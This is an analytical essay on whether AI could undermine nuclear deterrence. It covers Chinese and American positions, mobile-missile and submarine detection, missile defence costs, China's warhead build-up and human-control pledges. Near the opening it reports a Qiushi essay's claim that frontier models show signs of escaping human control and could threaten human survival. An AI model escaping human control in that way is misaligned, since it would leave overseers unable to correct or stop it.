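Chinese officials describe AI as strategically important but reject talk of winning. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay calling AI a "strategic technology" that is reshaping the international balance of power. The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human control and might come to threaten human survival. It urged governments to stop treating AI as a tool or weapon of rivalry, and objected to countries putting their own security above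 everyone else's. It recommended that cooperation start with less sensitive matters such as disaster relief and public health.

The essay did not call for slower development, and some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. China also has an interest in this position, because a country that is behind loses less from limits on the most advanced work, much as the Soviet Union risked little by renouncing first use in 1982. But Chinese state media are suspicious of limits that Americans propose. CNA quotes a *China Daily* editorial that dismissed the American executives' call for restraint as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance.

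Governments with smaller AI industries mostly want to avoid depending on the two leaders. In 2025 South Korea chose five teams to build national models and set a target of 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best. India is subsidising computing power and models that work in Indian languages, and Britain has set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million. These "sovereign AI" programmes are much too small to threaten a great power. They look more like insurance against losing access to foreign models, which even an American ally might want. According to Persuasion, after Anthropic released a weaker version of Mythos to the public in 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from it, and Anthropic had to disable both models. Sandys had a similar worry about American bombers in 1957, though he feared losing protection rather than access to a product.

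In 2026 Palantir, which sells AI software to the American armed forces, published a summary of *The Technological Republic*, a book by its chief executive, Alex Karp, and Nicholas Zamiska. In the summary, the company announced that the atomic age of deterrence was ending and that a new era of deterrence built on AI was "set to begin". This is a forecast, not a claim that AI has already taken over from nuclear weapons, and Palantir would profit if governments came to believe that it soon will.

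### Racing without substituting

Trump's statements are good evidence that he wants to win an AI race, and his government has acted on them by refusing international controls and promoting new data centres. But it has not always acted as if everything depends on winning. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let the American company Nvidia sell China its H200 chips, which are useful for training and running advanced models. A government that expected the leader in AI to dominate the world within a few years would be unlikely to let its main rival buy them.

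Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which suggests that the United States is partly racing an opponent with other priorities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, found that scholars tend to avoid the term "arms race" for the competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly civilian uses. Companies would spend heavily on better models even if no government thought of AI as a weapon.

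To substitute frontier AI for other forces, a government would also have to cut or forgo those forces because it expected a frontier model to deter the same attack. The United States has instead asked for more money for nuclear weapons, conventional forces and drones, and China is enlarging its nuclear and conventional forces while it develops AI. In October 1953 Wilson told the Joint Chiefs to assume that they could use atomic weapons, and they then agreed to a smaller army. No government has published a comparable instruction telling its planners to count on frontier AI and give up divisions, ships or warheads.

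## How AI affects reliance on nuclear weapons

AI may give some governments a reason to want more nuclear weapons. If AI helps one state find and destroy another's nuclear forces, the threatened state can build more warheads, hide them better or plan to launch them sooner. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) warned that the threatened state might adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed.

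Suppose a state wants *R* warheads to reach their targets after an enemy strikes first. If a share *s* of its arsenal survives the strike and a share *m* of the survivors gets through missile defences, it needs an arsenal of:

*W* = *R* / (*sm*)

A hypothetical state wants 20 warheads to reach their targets after it is attacked. It expects a tenth of its arsenal to survive the attack and four-fifths of the survivors to get through the enemy's defences, so it needs 250 warheads. If better sensors help the enemy halve the share that survives, it needs 500. If better defences then halve the share that gets through, it needs 1,000. The state could instead launch on warning. If nearly every missile leaves before the attack arrives, 50 warheads are enough even against the better defences, but a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

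Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a state with a large lead in AI might be able to disarm a rival by the mid-2030s. By contrast, Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said on the podcast *80,000 Hours* that they expect retaliation to remain possible unless AI advances so fast that rivals have no time to adapt.

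### Finding mobile missiles and submarines

China and Russia carry some of their long-range missiles on trucks that can drive between hiding places. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Software trained on pictures of the launchers could search this material quickly and shrink the area an attacker would have to bombard.

The attacker has to find every launcher at about the same time, deep inside a hostile country, and track each one until the attacker's weapons arrive. The defender can make this harder without advanced AI by hanging netting over roads, building decoys, and moving launchers at night or under cloud.

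Even very good tracking may not allow an attacker to destroy every launcher. If there are 100 launchers and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each, it has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 95 per cent, it would need a 99.95 per cent chance against each launcher. In practice the chances would not be independent, because one good decoy design could fool the tracking software everywhere. The attacker could not be sure whether the decoys would work without starting a war.

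A surprise attack in peacetime would be easier. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* points out that Russia and China normally keep their launchers in garrisons, and that most countries have only a fraction of their missile submarines at sea. The defender could keep more of both on patrol, but this would cost more and increase the risk of accidents.

Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar. Navies listen for them instead, but the quietest are so hard to hear that they sometimes collide with each other. Pimpale expects satellites to help. In some conditions, their radar can detect the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface, and their lasers might find a submarine up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Satellites would reveal its position only briefly, so underwater drones would then have to follow it.

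Most submarine-hunting drones cannot stay out for long or communicate over long distances without giving themselves away. Covering even part of an ocean would take an enormous number of them, and the defender could disable them or distract them with recordings of submarine noise. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed just one might still lose its cities.

Submarines have been vulnerable before, however. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, imagines that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times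 as fast. The field would then make a century of progress in a decade, before the last of the new American Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. This is a thought experiment rather than a forecast, but if research did speed up that much, Stefanick's estimate would be much less reassuring.

### Attacking command networks and stopping missiles

An attacker could also try to stop the order to retaliate from getting through. AI can already find software flaws that people have missed. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Chinese analysts worry about AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear systems. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks both the most plausible and the most uncertain of the ways AI might help disable a command network.

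An attacker cannot test malware on a nuclear state's real command network without risking discovery, and the target might mistake the malware for the start of a nuclear attack. Nuclear states also have backups. The American command system has more than 150 parts, and some countries' bunkers are about 700 metres underground. British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister in case the government is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. A cyberattack might delay the response long enough for the attacker to destroy more missiles, but it would be unlikely to prevent retaliation on its own.

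Missile defence would have to stop any missiles that survived. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting. If it fired four at each incoming missile, it could engage 11 missiles and would have about a 63 per cent chance of stopping them all, assuming that the interceptors fail independently. Decoys make the problem worse, because they usually cost less than the interceptors fired at them.

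Pimpale proposes putting about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, which could hit missiles soon after launch. At any moment, most would be over the wrong part of the world. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit. At that rate, 100,000 could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from one place, and fewer of the faster modern types. That might be enough to stop the missiles left after a very successful first strike, but it would not be enough if China launched a whole field of silos on warning.

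### Whether AI could make a disarming strike affordable

Pimpale thinks these obstacles have lasted because overcoming them costs too much, and expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military equipment to about a tenth. If an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million, the attacker can always afford to add missiles faster than the defender adds interceptors. If the interceptor costs $100,000 and the missile still costs $1 million, the defender has the advantage.

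The evidence for a tenfold cut in costs is thin. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and development took 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. Even if AI made both free, the companies' costs would fall only by a factor of two or three, so a tenfold cut would also require much cheaper production. Pimpale argues that this is possible because the price of many components mostly covers design and testing. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand.

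The attacker's costs would also have to fall much faster than the defender's. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months, but estimates that a state would need two to five years to build the necessary systems once its lead was large enough. China could watch the satellites being launched and use its own AI to respond. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States could "probably not" undo China's deterrent even if it reached AGI first. Russia is more exposed, according to the essay, because it relies on nuclear weapons but has almost no AI industry to help protect them.

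Improvements in software would be harder to notice than new satellites. If the United States became much better at analysing the images it already collects, China might not find out in time to respond. China might also imagine a breakthrough that had not happened, much as American officials imagined hundreds of Soviet missiles in 1959.

An imperfect strike may still be useful. American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Many academics reply that no president would accept the loss of even two. Winter-Levy and Lalwani call this a political question rather than a technical one. This uncertainty weakens their argument somewhat, because China has to plan for an American president who might accept the risk.

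The argument that nuclear deterrence will survive AI is still the stronger one for the next few years. An attacker would need several unproven systems to work together the first time, and would fail if even a few of the defender's warheads survived. But the defender's precautions are expensive, and some are dangerous. Governments may build more warheads, drive their launchers faster or let junior commanders fire without orders, as Eisenhower let senior ones do in the 1950s. Pimpale adds that they may sabotage the leading country's AI, which is the central threat in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Deterrence could therefore survive an AI arms race but become more expensive and more prone to accidents.

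### What Chinese researchers fear

The best public evidence that AI worries a nuclear power comes from China. On 23 November 2026 the *New York Times* published Chris Buckley's review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. Its main finding, according to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*, is that Chinese researchers fear American AI could help locate the missiles China would need to retaliate. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that China worries about an American attack on any weapon that leaves its hiding place.

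Two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing wrote that AI could cut the time the United States needs for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. American priorities give this scenario little support so far. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged that putting AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. This is only partly reassuring for China, because the United States would use intelligence analysis to find Chinese missiles.

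La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) cautions that the review contains no official Chinese statement and does not show that AI can already find hidden or mobile missiles. Military researchers may also exaggerate a threat to win funding for their programmes, as the American armed services did.

The fear that AI could upset the nuclear balance predates today's AI models. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a SIPRI study (Saalman, 2026), describes a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The report argued that AI could upset the balance merely by making retaliation less credible, even without being able to destroy every missile. It predicted that states would respond with deception, attacks on sensors and more dangerous weapons. It also identified possible benefits, such as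 better information about an opponent's intentions.

Saalman notes that Chinese studies draw heavily on Western writing about AI and nuclear weapons. Some of the fear may therefore come from American speculation rather than from anything Chinese intelligence has observed, but it could still influence Chinese policy.

### Why China is building more warheads

China has about 620 warheads, and the Pentagon expects it to have around 1,000 by 2030. It has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts. According to Defence Industry Europe, SIPRI found that by January 2026 China had loaded hundreds of missiles into three silo fields there. In July China tested a long-range missile from a submarine. More silos give an attacker more targets, and submarines are harder to find, so both are consistent with a government worried about a first strike.

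Recent AI cannot have started China's nuclear build-up. Xi Jinping began it about ten years ago so that enough missiles would survive an attack, according to *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Researchers found the missile silo fields in satellite photographs in 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Older worries about satellites, accurate missiles and American missile defence could explain the build-up without AI.

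Missile defence has since become a larger grievance. In May 2025 China and Russia issued a joint statement objecting to Golden Dome, President Trump's plan for a national defence that includes interceptors in space. They also objected that the plan supports ways of hitting missiles before launch, as reported in ECNS's *China, Russia urge nuclear-weapon states to abandon Cold War mentality* (2025). They repeated their objection to the plan in May 2026, according to the South China Morning Post. Golden Dome came too late to explain why China built its silos, but it gives China a reason to keep putting missiles in them.

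China may also want more than the ability to retaliate. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace noted in 2024 that China had declared an ambition to build a "powerful strategic deterrent capability system" and was showing more interest in launching while under attack. A larger arsenal could bring China status or discourage the United States from intervening in a war over Taiwan. China already had several reasons to build up its arsenal, and AI is best understood as a newer reason to continue.

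The United States may respond by adding to its own forces. SIPRI reports that American supporters of a larger arsenal cite China's new weapons as a reason to put more warheads on existing missiles. If that happened, Chinese planners would have to allow for a stronger first strike, whether or not AI had improved US targeting.

### Human control and the Shenzhen talks

In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden, meeting in Lima, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he would not call this an agreement. The two governments had put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting. That sentence was narrower than American policy, which since 2022 had promised human involvement in the actions that inform and carry out a president's decision.

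No official talks on the subject followed. In a November 2025 policy paper, China went back to promising human control of "relevant weapon systems", without mentioning nuclear ones. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) calls the principle of human control necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions or on a way to hold each other to it.

A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons would also do little to protect China's missiles. A president could keep that promise and still order a first strike on targets that AI had found. The promise is meant to stop a machine from starting a war by itself, but Chinese researchers mainly fear that AI will make leaders more tempted to attack.

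At Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin promised talks on nuclear risks but did not discuss AI in nuclear weapons, according to 聯合新聞網. Trump and Xi discussed military AI separately. Bessent, the treasury secretary, said they had agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The official Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), was vaguer, saying Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how anyone would verify that humans remain in control.

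China refuses to join the nuclear treaty that Trump wants because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Fear of American AI gives China another reason to refuse. A treaty that also limited interceptors and surveillance satellites, as Pimpale suggests, would address more of China's concerns. But the United States would have to give up part of its technological lead, and Pimpale doubts that a leading state would see any reason to do so.
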